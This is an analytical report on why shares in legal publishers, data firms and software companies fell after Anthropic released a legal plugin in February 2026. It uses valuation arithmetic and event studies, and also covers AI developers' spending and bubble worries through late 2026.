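Shares in investment firms that lend to or own software companies also fell. On Tuesday Ares Management lost 10.2%, Blue Owl Capital 9.8% and KKR 9.7%. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer attributed the fall to fear that software companies might struggle to repay their loans if they lost customers to AI. Ford and Reinicke reported that over the previous four weeks, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies had fallen to prices that suggest a serious risk of default.

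On Wednesday, Ares executive Kort Schnabel tried to reassure investors by saying that the group's main lending fund had very few borrowers that AI could disrupt. Shares in Ares and similar firms recovered by 0.2% to 5% that day.

### From 5 to 13 February

Prices moved in both directions over the following days. On Thursday 5 February LSEG gained 5.5%, Sage 2.7% and RELX 2.3%, according to MoneyAM (2026). LSEG benefited from strong results at Tradeweb, a trading business in which it owns a majority stake. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 later that day. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reported that financial services shares fell in response because the model could analyze company accounts and filings.

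Raitano (2026) reported that LSEG was down 4.5% and RELX 4% on Friday morning, enough to wipe out most or all of Thursday's gains. American software shares rose 2% the same day, but BNN Bloomberg calculated in *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) that they had trailed the S&P 500 by almost 24 percentage points over three months. That was close to the widest gap in 30 years of data.

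RELX fell another 6.2% on 11 February, the day before its annual results. It closed at 2,013p, 22% below its price before the plugin sell-off (Alliance News, 2026). St James's Place, a British wealth manager, fell 13.4% that day, the most in the FTSE 100.

By 12 February, investors were looking for the next industry that AI might disrupt. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% that day. AppLovin, an advertising software company, lost 19.7%, even though it had just reported a higher profit than analysts expected. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches for next* (Choe, 2026) also quoted bond strategists at the Swiss bank UBS who expected AI to cause more defaults among companies with weak credit. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, dropped 12.3% for reasons other than competition from AI. It had warned of lower profit margins, which analysts linked to the rising price of computer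 memory.

Advisor Perspectives' *Investors Snub Software Dip* (2026), a Bloomberg article from 17 February, reported that worry about AI had reached industries from financial services to logistics. A group of European shares that UBS considered vulnerable to AI, including Wolters Kluwer, Pearson and Capgemini, had lost 18% since the start of the year.

Software companies had lost more. Cingari reported that the American software sector fell 14.5% in January and a further 10% in less than two weeks of February. Together, those two falls amount to a loss of about 23%. In Europe, the largest software companies had similar losses for the year so far:

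- **SAP**, the German maker of business management software, was down about 20%. Most of that came in late January, when the company's forecast for its cloud business disappointed investors.
- **Dassault Systèmes**, the French maker of 3D design software, was down about 25% by Cingari's count. Bloomberg put the loss at 32% on 17 February.
- **Sage** was down about 25%. It lost 17% in February alone and was on course for its worst month since 2002.

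The plugin sell-off therefore explains much more of Sage's loss than of SAP's.

### Did the companies closest to the plugin's work fall most?

Companies with legal products or contract software fell somewhat further, on average, than the others in the first table. These five (LegalZoom, Thomson Reuters, RELX, Wolters Kluwer and DocuSign) fell by an average of about 15% on 3 February, compared with about 12% for the two financial data companies, LSEG and FactSet, and about 7% for Pearson, Experian and Sage.

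But even the legal companies do work that only loosely matches the plugin's. Morningstar pointed out that the plugin "has nothing to do with legal research", the main strength of Thomson Reuters' and RELX's legal businesses. DocuSign is best known for collecting signatures, which a company still needs after Claude has reviewed a contract.

The three publishers' shares also fell by similar amounts even though the companies depend on legal work to very different degrees. The legal division earns 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters but only 12% at RELX. If each division's share of a company's value matches its share of profit, RELX's 14.4% fall was larger than the value of its entire legal division, while Thomson Reuters' fall equalled about a third of the value of its legal division. Unless investors had valued RELX's legal business unusually highly, they must also have marked down its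 scientific journals, risk data or exhibitions.

Experian and Pearson had even less to do with the plugin. Neither Claude nor the plugin includes Experian's credit records, and none of Anthropic's eleven plugins was for schools. Yet shares in Equifax, an American company that also keeps credit records, fell 12.1%, more than DocuSign's.

LSEG is the clearest example of a company whose shares fell sharply without direct competition from Anthropic. Evans (2026) wrote in *AI software sell-off* that LSEG's business did not overlap with what Anthropic had released. LSEG also had a partnership with Anthropic, and UBS expected it to increase the use of LSEG's data. Its shares still fell almost as far as those of Wolters Kluwer.

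## Why did a free plugin move share prices so far?

Share prices fell because investors lowered their expectations for later years, and most of a share's price depends on those years. The plugin can't have taken much business from the publishers by 3 February, because it had been available for only one full working day.

### The arithmetic of a share price

An investor who values a company adds up the cash it will generate for its owners in every future year, and counts later cash for less. A dollar due in twenty years is worth much less than a dollar today, because the investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the dollar may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for taking that risk. If cash flow grows at the same rate every year, the sum reduces to a short formula:

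value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose a company will generate $100 million in cash next year, and investors demand a 9% annual return and expect the cash flow to grow 6% a year. The company is then worth $100 million / 0.03, or $3,333 million, which is 33 times next year's cash flow. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5.5%, the value falls 14% to $100 million / 0.035, or $2,857 million, which is 28.6 times next year's cash flow. RELX lost about the same percentage on 3 February. These rates are illustrative, not estimates for RELX.

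Next year's cash flow is the same in both cases. In the tenth year the company generates $162 million instead of $169 million, only 4% less. But the gap keeps widening, and at the original rates about 76% of the company's value comes from cash it will generate after year ten. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) used a more detailed model of OpenAI and Anthropic and also found that, in the main case, about three quarters of each company's value came from cash generated after year ten.

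| Expected growth | Value as a multiple of next year's cash flow | Change from the 6% case |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 33.3 | – |
| 5.5% | 28.6 | −14% |
| 5% | 25.0 | −25% |
| 4% | 20.0 | −40% |
| 3% | 16.7 | −50% |

Investors can also reach 28.6 times without lowering their growth forecast. They may feel less sure of the future and demand a return of 9.5% a year instead of 9%. Or they may see a two-in-seven chance that growth will be 3% instead of 6%, and pay the probability-weighted average of the two values. So a 14% fall doesn't mean most investors expected AI to harm the company.

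The economist Ed Yardeni described the fall in software shares similarly. In a note quoted by Edwards (2026) in *Tech stocks go into free fall*, he said it was too early to tell how useful Anthropic's tools would be, "but investors decided to cut the valuation multiples of software stocks".

No company can grow by 6% forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy, and the formula gives no sensible answer if growth reaches the discount rate. So analysts usually forecast each of the first ten years or so separately and apply the formula only to the years after that.

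Cutting expected growth by half a percentage point lowers the company's value by 14% only if investors expect the slowdown to be permanent. Suppose the same company grows by 6% for ten years and by 3% from then on. Cutting the first figure to 5.5% lowers its value by only 3%. To lower it by 14%, investors would have to cut their forecast for those ten years to about 3.75%.

### Was there anything new in the plugin?

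The plugin was news because Anthropic had written it. As Goodman wrote in the Law Gazette, the maker of an underlying model was for the first time packaging complete workflows that might compete with the established legal companies. The plugin itself showed investors little about what Claude could do, since it consists of plain-English instructions, and any company with a good playbook could have written its own.

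The publishers' share prices had partly reflected the extra growth expected from AI assistants. If lawyers can get a tolerable assistant from the model maker at no extra charge, a publisher may keep every existing customer and still lose that growth. Under the valuation formula, a lasting loss of growth lowers the value of a share the most.

Ford and Reinicke reported that investors did not see the legal tool as a game-changer on its own, but took the four-paragraph announcement seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had helped transform software development over the previous year. Jackson Ader of the investment bank KeyBanc warned that tools for sales, marketing or finance might come next. Anthropic had already released plugins for all three, on the same day as the legal one.

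Some evidence suggests that agents were spreading quickly at the time. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They measured what share of all tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, came from responses that ended with the model calling another program. That share rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 29.5% in January 2026 and 44.8% in February.

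OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's use of such models, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers. The paper did not come out until November, so investors did not have these figures in February. But the figures fit what Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, told Ford and Reinicke about AI changing the world: "In the past few weeks, we have seen signs of it in practice."

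Investors in private companies drew a different conclusion about legal software. The Law Gazette reported that Legora, a European start-up that sells AI to lawyers, was in talks to raise $400 million at a valuation of $5–6 billion, four months after its previous round. Lawhive, a law firm built around AI, raised $60 million two days after the fall. Legora's product is much closer to the plugin than Experian's credit records are, so investors who expected Anthropic to take over the field should have been wary of Legora too. These deals take weeks to negotiate, though, so the investors may have made their decisions before the fall. They could also have backed the start-ups because they expected them to take business from the publishers.

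### Why did prices move on Tuesday and not on Friday?

Anthropic published the plugin's files on Friday 30 January. On Monday American shares rose on good factory figures, and the publishers' shares did not fall sharply until Tuesday. If the plugin caused the fall, investors were slow to react to it.

Such a delay has a precedent. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how investors responded to two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on its use and outside analyses had circulated. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% over those days. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, investors reacted almost immediately.

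The DeepSeek precedent makes a delay of two trading days plausible, but it doesn't fully explain this one. The market reacted to DeepSeek when people learned more about the model, whereas by Tuesday morning the plugin hadn't been out long enough to produce meaningful figures on its use. A simpler possibility is that most people who trade RELX shares don't follow free software releases, and took until Tuesday to hear about the plugin and work out which companies' shares to sell.

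Investors also had other AI news to consider. On a recent earnings call, managers at Palantir, an American data analysis company, had said they could use AI to move customers to a new version of SAP's business software in "as little as two weeks", work that used to take years. Edwards gave this claim as the main reason for Tuesday's selling.

Jefferies analysts who cover Indian IT companies cited Palantir's claim and the Cowork plugins together. They noted that these companies earn 40–70% of their revenue from services such as installing and maintaining business software, and they expected AI to slow the companies' growth for one to two years. SAP disagreed with Palantir, arguing that agents would still need the orderly data and established processes that its software provides.

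When Cowork launched on 12 January, it could already read a folder of contracts and compare them, but no one-day fall of similar size followed. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that investors were responding to what the technology could do. Cowork's price may partly explain the weaker reaction, since it cost at least $100 a month at first.

The more convincing difference is that Cowork was a general assistant, while the plugins were named after professions, so an investor who read "legal" knew which shares to sell. On this reading, the news was what the plugins revealed about Anthropic's intentions. American software shares fell sharply in January, however, so Cowork may also have affected prices, only more slowly.

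### How far had the shares already fallen?

The S&P North American software index fell 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008, according to Fintool's *The SaaSpocalypse* (2026). That market report is AI-written, but its figure is close to Cingari's. By 6 February, the index was down more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat (Struta, 2026).

RELX's shares had been falling for longer. eWeek's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* noted that after the fall on 3 February they were worth about half as much as a year earlier. The prices that Indyk and Masoni reported that morning imply a peak of roughly 4,200p in February 2025. The shares stood at 2,585p on Monday 2 February and 2,214p at Tuesday's close, so about four fifths of the fall from the peak came before investors reacted to the plugin.

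Pringle (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank saw the February falls as investors lowering expectations that had perhaps been too optimistic. Established companies had given them some reason to do so. Microsoft had announced in late January that 15 million people were paying for its AI assistant, Copilot, a small share of the hundreds of millions who use its software. Ford and Reinicke wrote that many other software companies' AI products had also produced disappointing results.

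Accumulated worry explains why investors were ready to sell, but it makes the size of Tuesday's fall more puzzling, because when a price already allows for a good deal of bad news, the same percentage fall requires a larger cut to the growth forecast. In the formula, with a discount rate of 9% and initial growth of 6%, RELX's slide of nearly two fifths before Tuesday is equivalent to investors lowering their growth forecast to about 4.1%. A further fall of 14.4% requires a cut to about 3.3%. That is a cut of 0.8 of a percentage point, compared with half a point at the higher price.

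A comparison of the two European publishers is weak evidence, but it suggests that something besides old worry affected the size of the fall. Wolters Kluwer had already lost more than RELX, with over half its value gone by Monday, but it fell slightly less on Tuesday, by 13%. If old worry had determined the size of the fall, the shares that had already lost most might have been expected to lose most that day.

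### Selling that leads to more selling

Some shareholders sell for reasons that have little to do with the company. Gil Luria, a managing director at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that "stocks go down enough then that creates negative momentum, and then other people sell".

Withdrawals from broad index funds cannot explain why LSEG lost 12.8% on 3 February, although index funds often get the blame for such falls. A fund that tracks the whole market doesn't have to sell a share because its price has fallen, since the value of its holding shrinks in line with the index. It sells only when customers withdraw money, and then it sells a slice of everything. Heavy withdrawals would therefore have pushed down the whole market, but the FTSE 100 lost just 0.26% that day.

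Funds and baskets built around one theme are a more likely channel. Investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and UBS create these baskets so that a client can buy or sell shares in dozens of companies in a single trade. Suppose Experian makes up 3% of a basket of companies that AI might disrupt. A client who sells $100 million of the basket sells $3 million of Experian shares without needing an opinion on its credit-records business.

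Hedge funds can push prices down further by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Many professional investors also have limits on how much they may lose, so if a share they own falls far enough, they have to sell it whether or not they think the price is fair.

On 3 February, RELX was already down 13% at 13:43 in London, before the New York exchanges opened, so selling of American software funds during regular trading did not start its fall. Much of Pearson's and LSEG's fall came in the afternoon, as American shares fell too. Basket selling could explain that timing, but investors could equally have seen the falls in New York and concluded that the threat was wider than they had thought.

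The effect of forced selling should also fade, because once it ends, other investors can buy the underpriced shares and prices recover. Thomson Reuters did gain almost 2% on Wednesday, but RELX did not recover, and on 11 February it was 22% below its price before the plugin sell-off. Forced selling probably made the fall on 3 February worse, especially for the companies furthest from legal work, but by itself it is a poor explanation for a loss that was still growing a week later.

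### What event studies can show

Economists measure the effect of news on share prices with an event study. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, from several months of earlier prices. They then compare its return around the event with the return that this relationship predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market return is zero. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

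If we assume, for illustration, that β is 1 and α is 0, the wider market accounts for almost none of RELX's fall on 3 February. RELX fell 14.4% and the FTSE 100 fell 0.26%, so the abnormal return was about −14.1%.

The choice of comparison can matter much more. EPAM Systems, the American IT consultancy, fell 12.9% that day. Its abnormal return was about −12% compared with the S&P 500, but about −7% compared with the software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks, which fell 6%. Only the larger figure includes the effect of the fear that hit the whole software industry.

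#### Three studies of AI news

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines how much shares moved in response to 29 AI model releases by five leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski first measured how each American company's shares had moved with worldwide growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the fifth of companies whose shares had risen most with AI use to the fifth at the opposite end.

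From the release to five trading days later, the first group outperformed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the statistical evidence for it. The gap began to open before the releases, so investors may have anticipated some of them.

A one-day fall of 14% is far larger than an average gap of one or two percent, but averages over large groups of companies and 29 events hide big individual moves. The measure also reflects how shares behaved in the past, not whether AI threatens what a company sells. AppLovin ranked highest on it of all S&P 500 companies, then lost almost a fifth of its value on 12 February, when investors were selling shares in companies they thought AI might hurt.

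*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) focuses on AI agents and uses three dates in early 2026: a Claude Code webinar on 27 January, news on 24 February about using AI to modernize old software, and an Anthropic report about jobs on 5 March. The sample had 31 companies. Eight, including IBM and EPAM, maintain or replace old computer systems for others. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that depend on such systems. The remaining seven, including Microsoft and Salesforce, served as the benchmark.

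The largest effect came in February, but its size depends heavily on which days are counted:

| Days counted around 24 February | IT vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| That day and the next | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| The day before to the day after | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| Three trading days either side | −7.63% | −4.80% |

About six sevenths of the three-day fall in the vendors' shares came on the day before the official event, when CNBC had already covered the story. The vendors did worst in every version of the analysis, as Gong noted, but measuring from 24 February would suggest that the news had hardly mattered.

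Gong also scored companies on how often their official filings mentioned old technology, but the score did not reliably predict the falls. A company's type of business predicted them better, though the small sample makes this uncertain. Investors seem to have sorted companies into broad categories without looking closely at how exposed each one was. This resembles what happened on 3 February, when shares in three publishers with very different amounts of legal business fell by similar percentages.

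The financial research firm Prometeia found that investors' response to AI news had turned negative. According to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*, Prometeia added 13 events from May 2025 to February 2026 to an earlier study of S&P 500 companies. It adjusted returns for the market, company size and how cheap each share was relative to the company's accounts.

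In the ten days after the newer events, shares in software and IT companies returned 0.75% less than expected. After events between 2022 and 2025, they had returned 0.37% more. Returns on financial companies' shares went from 0.32% above expectations to 0.33% below.

The change of direction is credible, but these figures can't show that the 13 events caused it. Prometeia measured returns from five days before each event to ten days after, a window of 16 trading days. Thirteen windows total 208 trading days, about as many as in those ten months. Unless many of the events fell close together, the windows must cover most of the period, so a steady decline in software shares would look much like a response to news.

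#### From lower costs to lower sales

The reversal is clearer when compared with the market's reaction to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each company's employees' work AI could do. After the release, companies with more exposed workforces earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the others. Investors apparently expected those companies to save on labor.

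In 2026, companies' products, as well as their workforces, were exposed to AI. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues cite a working paper by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the Cowork plugins. An AI that can read contracts may reduce both RELX's cost of editing a legal database and the price customers will pay for it. The share price depends on which effect investors think is larger.

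Green and colleagues' finding is the most direct evidence that investors were discriminating between companies. But nearly all software and data companies sell products that are easy to deliver digitally, and many of their shares had been falling for months, so the finding is consistent with both a response to the plugin and a continuation of January's decline.

#### One week with too much news

An event study works best with many separate events, because unrelated news then tends to average out. This case has only one event, in a week with many other announcements. PayPal and Publicis reported results on Tuesday. On Wednesday Alphabet announced higher spending on AI than investors had expected, and the chip designer Arm gave a disappointing forecast. On Thursday Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released a coding assistant that, according to Fortune (2026), could also write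 documents and presentations.

A study limited to 3 February avoids the later announcements and can leave out companies that reported results that day. RELX did not publish its results until 12 February, so they cannot explain its fall on 3 February. But Palantir's claims could still have affected prices that day. Adding more companies would help less than it seems to, because their shares moved together, so thirty software companies falling on one morning are closer to one observation than to thirty.

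The choice of date causes a deeper problem. Counting from Friday, when Anthropic published the files, includes a day on which little happened. Counting from Tuesday means choosing the date because the shares fell, so the fall is no longer a fair test of whether the plugin mattered. An event study can show that RELX's 14.4% fall was far larger than normal, but not how much of it came from the plugin, Palantir or a year of worry.

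### Cause or occasion?

O'Rourke did not think investors had overreacted, but investors and analysts who spoke to Struta thought they might have. One common argument for overreaction was that nothing had yet gone wrong. Ford and Reinicke noted that ServiceNow and Salesforce, two leading software companies, had not missed their earnings forecasts or told investors that they were losing customers because of AI. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a share price depends partly on profits after 2036, and one quarter's results reveal little about those. For the same reason, investors had almost no evidence for the pessimistic view.

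The evidence that the plugin caused the falls is strongest for the legal publishers. Their shares fell first, before New York opened, and fell further than those of most other information companies. General worry about software and Palantir's claims about SAP don't explain why RELX and Wolters Kluwer in particular fell on the morning of 3 February. Without the plugin, that day would probably not have been their worst in decades.

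For Experian, Pearson and most software companies, the plugin looks more like an occasion for selling than the cause. It did none of the work they charge for, and much of the software industry's loss came before Tuesday. If investors were waiting for a reason to sell, other announcements should have had similar effects, and one did within three weeks. In late February IBM had its steepest one-day fall since 2000, after Anthropic promoted Claude's ability to modernize programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The idea was not new, as Gong lists an August 2025 Anthropic webinar on modernizing old financial systems.

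## Why did AI developers' shares fall in the same week?

Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon fell in the same week, although the companies building AI should have gained if it was about to take business from publishers and software makers. Some companies had bad news of their own, but many investors also doubted that AI would earn back what it cost.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares in February, so investors who expected Anthropic to succeed could not buy its shares on the stock market. The AI companies that were listed mostly supplied or financed such developers, or built models as a smaller part of their business. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run AI models. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon rent out computing power from data centers full of those chips, and Alphabet, which owns Google, also develops the Gemini models.

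### Which AI shares fell, and when?

The table gives closing prices from RTHK's *Nasdaq dragged down by renewed angst over AI valuation* (2026) for 3 February, Reuters' *Wall Street ends down as AI worries slam tech stocks* (2026) for 4 February, and CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) for 5 February.

| Day | Company | Fall | Company news |
|---|---|---|---|
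| 3 February | Nvidia | almost 3% | None that day |
| 3 February | Microsoft | almost 3% | None that day |
| 4 February | AMD | 17% | Disappointing revenue forecast |
| 4 February | Palantir | almost 12% | Strong results two days earlier |
| 4 February | Nvidia | 3.4% | None that day |
| 4 February | Alphabet | almost 2% | Results due that evening |
| 5 February | Alphabet | 0.55% | Spending plan announced the evening before |
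| 5 February | Amazon | 4.4% | Results due that evening |

Some articles say Nvidia fell 3.8% and Microsoft 3.2% on 3 February. Those figures match the ones in *Wall Street tumbles as traders fret about AI disruption*, which Randewich and Dikshit (2026) wrote while the exchanges were still open.

AMD's fall, the largest, is weak evidence of a general loss of faith in AI. Its forecast suggested it was struggling to compete with Nvidia. Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers, gained 13.8% that day after raising its own forecast. Palantir had risen almost 7% on Tuesday, so after Wednesday's fall it was only about 6% below Monday's close.

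Nvidia's two falls are harder to explain with company news. Investors were moving money out of expensive technology shares and into cheaper companies, and on Wednesday seven of the eleven industry groups in the S&P 500 rose. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Reuters that investors were struggling to value the shares because both the construction of AI infrastructure and the spread of AI tools were unprecedented.

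### How much did the companies plan to spend?

After trading closed on Wednesday, Alphabet announced capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) of $175–185 billion for 2026. It had spent $91 billion in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Alphabet plots massive CapEx increase for 2026*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) reported that analysts had expected $119.5 billion for 2026. Alphabet might therefore have up to $65 billion less cash left over in 2026 than they had assumed.

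Amazon followed on Thursday evening with a plan to spend about $200 billion, up from an estimated $125 billion in 2025. GeekWire noted that Amazon's total includes warehouses for its online shop. Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion, and Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in its latest quarter, 66% more than a year earlier. If Microsoft kept up that pace for a year, the four companies together would spend up to $670 billion.

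If Alphabet spent $180 billion on equipment that lasted five years, and its shareholders wanted a 10% annual return, the equipment would have to bring in about $47 billion a year after running costs. If newer chips made it obsolete after three years, it would have to bring in about $72 billion a year. Google's cloud business had revenue of $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $71 billion, before costs. The comparison is rough because Alphabet also uses its data centers for search and advertising, and the buildings outlast the chips.

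Investors punished some large spending plans more than others. Alphabet's shares rose 2% in late trading on Wednesday and ended Thursday only slightly lower. Amazon's shares fell 4.4% on Thursday before the company had announced anything, perhaps because investors expected a plan like Alphabet's. They fell a further 10% after the close, but few shares trade at that hour, so that figure is less reliable than a closing price.

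Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 48% in a year, while Amazon (2026) reported growth of 24% for its cloud business, AWS. Amazon had also missed profit forecasts. The different reactions suggest that investors were considering the return each company would get on its spending. Amundi, a European asset manager, interpreted even the fall in software shares as a demand for clearer evidence of returns on AI investment.

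### Can AI be both too powerful and too expensive?

Investors feared that AI worked well enough to destroy other companies' profits, and also that its developers would never recover what they spent on it.

The two conflict if the returns are poor because AI doesn't work well enough. In that case, law firms and companies would keep paying for Westlaw and LexisNexis, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX should rise when investors lose faith in AI. Equally, if AI does replace specialist software and only a few companies can supply that AI, those companies should become very profitable.

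But both fears can come true if AI developers compete on price. Suppose companies pay $100 million a year for contract software, and an AI model can do the same work at a running cost of $20 million. Its developer also needs $30 million a year to recover what it spent on training the model and building data centers. With no competitors, the developer could charge $90 million and have $70 million left after running costs, $40 million more than it needs.

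If a competitor offers an equally good model, each developer can win customers by cutting its price, and any price above the running cost is better than leaving a finished data center idle. If the price falls to $25 million, only $5 million is left after running costs to cover the $30 million. The software makers have then lost their sales, the AI developers are losing money, and the customers are saving $75 million a year.

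Some later evidence supports this. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform, on how much text its customers processed with OpenAI's models. The volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices rose only about 15%, so the average price must have fallen by roughly 40%, whether because OpenAI charged less or because customers chose its cheaper models. These figures cover only a small part of the market and a single month's change.

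Both fears can also come true if AI is adopted slowly. A publisher might lose its customers gradually over fifteen years, while a cloud company has to replace its chips after five and repay its lenders on fixed dates. AI could then prove as useful as its builders hoped, but too late for investors in the first data centers to earn the return they expected.

Microsoft was exposed to both fears. It sells office software, often priced per user, and customers whose AI agents do more of the work may need fewer users. But Microsoft also rents computing power to AI developers and owns part of OpenAI, which pays it a share of revenue. If AI replaces software, Microsoft could lose subscriptions but gain cloud customers. Its subscriptions are safer if AI disappoints, but its data centers may be underused. A price war among AI developers could hurt both its software sales and its income from those developers.

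On 3 February, Microsoft's shares fell less than the S&P software index, which lost 3.8%, and about as much as those of Nvidia, which has no office software business. Microsoft's share price that day therefore does not show which outcome investors feared.

### What is an AI bubble?

A bubble is a period when prices rise far above what an asset's future earnings justify, usually because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. People also use "AI bubble" to mean excessive spending on data centers, which can happen even when share prices are reasonable.

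A technology can succeed and still produce a bubble. The internet became as important as its promoters had hoped, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002. Evidence that AI is useful therefore doesn't rule out a bubble. A fall in share prices doesn't prove there was one either, since investors can also be too pessimistic.

A better test is to work out how much an AI company would have to sell to justify its valuation, then track its progress towards that figure. Peterson did this for OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and for Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion. The cash margin in the table is the share of revenue left after running costs, tax and investment once the business is mature.

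| | Investors want 15% a year, cash margin 25% | Investors want 10% a year, cash margin 40% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue needed in year ten | $1,321 billion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue needed in year ten | $1,469 billion | $386 billion |
| Annual growth needed, OpenAI | 49% | 31% |
| Annual growth needed, Anthropic | 41% | 23% |
| Both companies' share of a $5 trillion market | 56% | 15% |

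The $5 trillion is a hypothetical figure for world spending on AI software and services in 2036. The stricter assumptions require almost four times as much revenue as the looser ones, and neither set is absurd. Careful investors could therefore disagree about whether these prices were a bubble, even after several years of results.

Idle data centers, falling prices without a matching rise in use, or customers who don't renew would be stronger evidence of overspending than a share price. So would sales that depend on the seller's own money. For example, if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no user of AI has paid for anything yet.

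### Why did private investors pay more for Anthropic?

On 12 February, nine days after the software shares fell, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, more than double the $183 billion of September 2025. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the round with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). Stock-market investors were more nervous, and the S&P 500 fell that day.

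Private investors had reason to pay more for Anthropic because its revenue was growing faster than its valuation. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $14 billion after growing more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The valuation was about 27 times that revenue. By May the annual rate was above $47 billion, so a valuation of $965 billion was at most about 20.5 times revenue. Anthropic had yet to make a profit, however. In 2025 it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to reports that Peterson cites.

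However, the private price is not directly comparable with a stock-market price. Investors may have agreed on much of this deal before 3 February, as with the Legora and Lawhive deals. Those who thought $380 billion was too high could only decline to invest, whereas investors who think a listed company is overpriced can push down its price by selling its shares short.

Private investors may also get extra protection. They bought about 7.9% of Anthropic for $30 billion. If someone later bought the whole company for $100 billion, an ordinary 7.9% stake would bring in $7.9 billion, but investors with a right to be repaid first would receive $30 billion. That right would make their shares worth more than ordinary ones, so a headline valuation that applies the price they paid to every share would be too high.

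Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Anthropic's February funding round, and both can also earn money from its spending on computing power and chips. They could therefore accept a higher share price than investors that sell nothing to Anthropic.

### How does the bubble worry stand in late 2026?

Spending on AI kept growing after February. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. That rules out an early collapse in demand for chips. But Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' capital expenditure, so it doesn't show whether those companies are earning the money back. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products, 56% of its sales of those products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

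An extra week also inflates Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter. Weekly revenue would rise by only about 4%, compared with 20% growth in the quarter just reported.

Despite the results, AI shares fell much further than they had in February. On 20 November Nvidia lost about 14%, which left it more than 40% below its peak of 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite closed at 22,618, within half a percent of its close on 5 February. Worry about overspending was one of several causes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned (he has since returned), and the American financial regulator was reportedly examining the company's accounts. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) also cites election victories for candidates who wanted to slow the building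 of data centers.

Debt has made the question more serious since February. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. Shareholders bear the loss when a data center funded from profits fails, but if the company borrowed to build it, the loss can spread to lenders. The Bank found that the autumn's falls had done little damage outside the stock market, but warned that a more severe shock might do more.

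AI developers have fixed commitments too. Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and it must pay roughly 80% of that even if it doesn't need the capacity. Spread evenly over ten years, the fixed part is about $41 billion a year. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts with it.

The clearest recent warning was OpenAI's annualized revenue. At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On 4 December, after the news came out, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia fell 7.8%, although there were also reports that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

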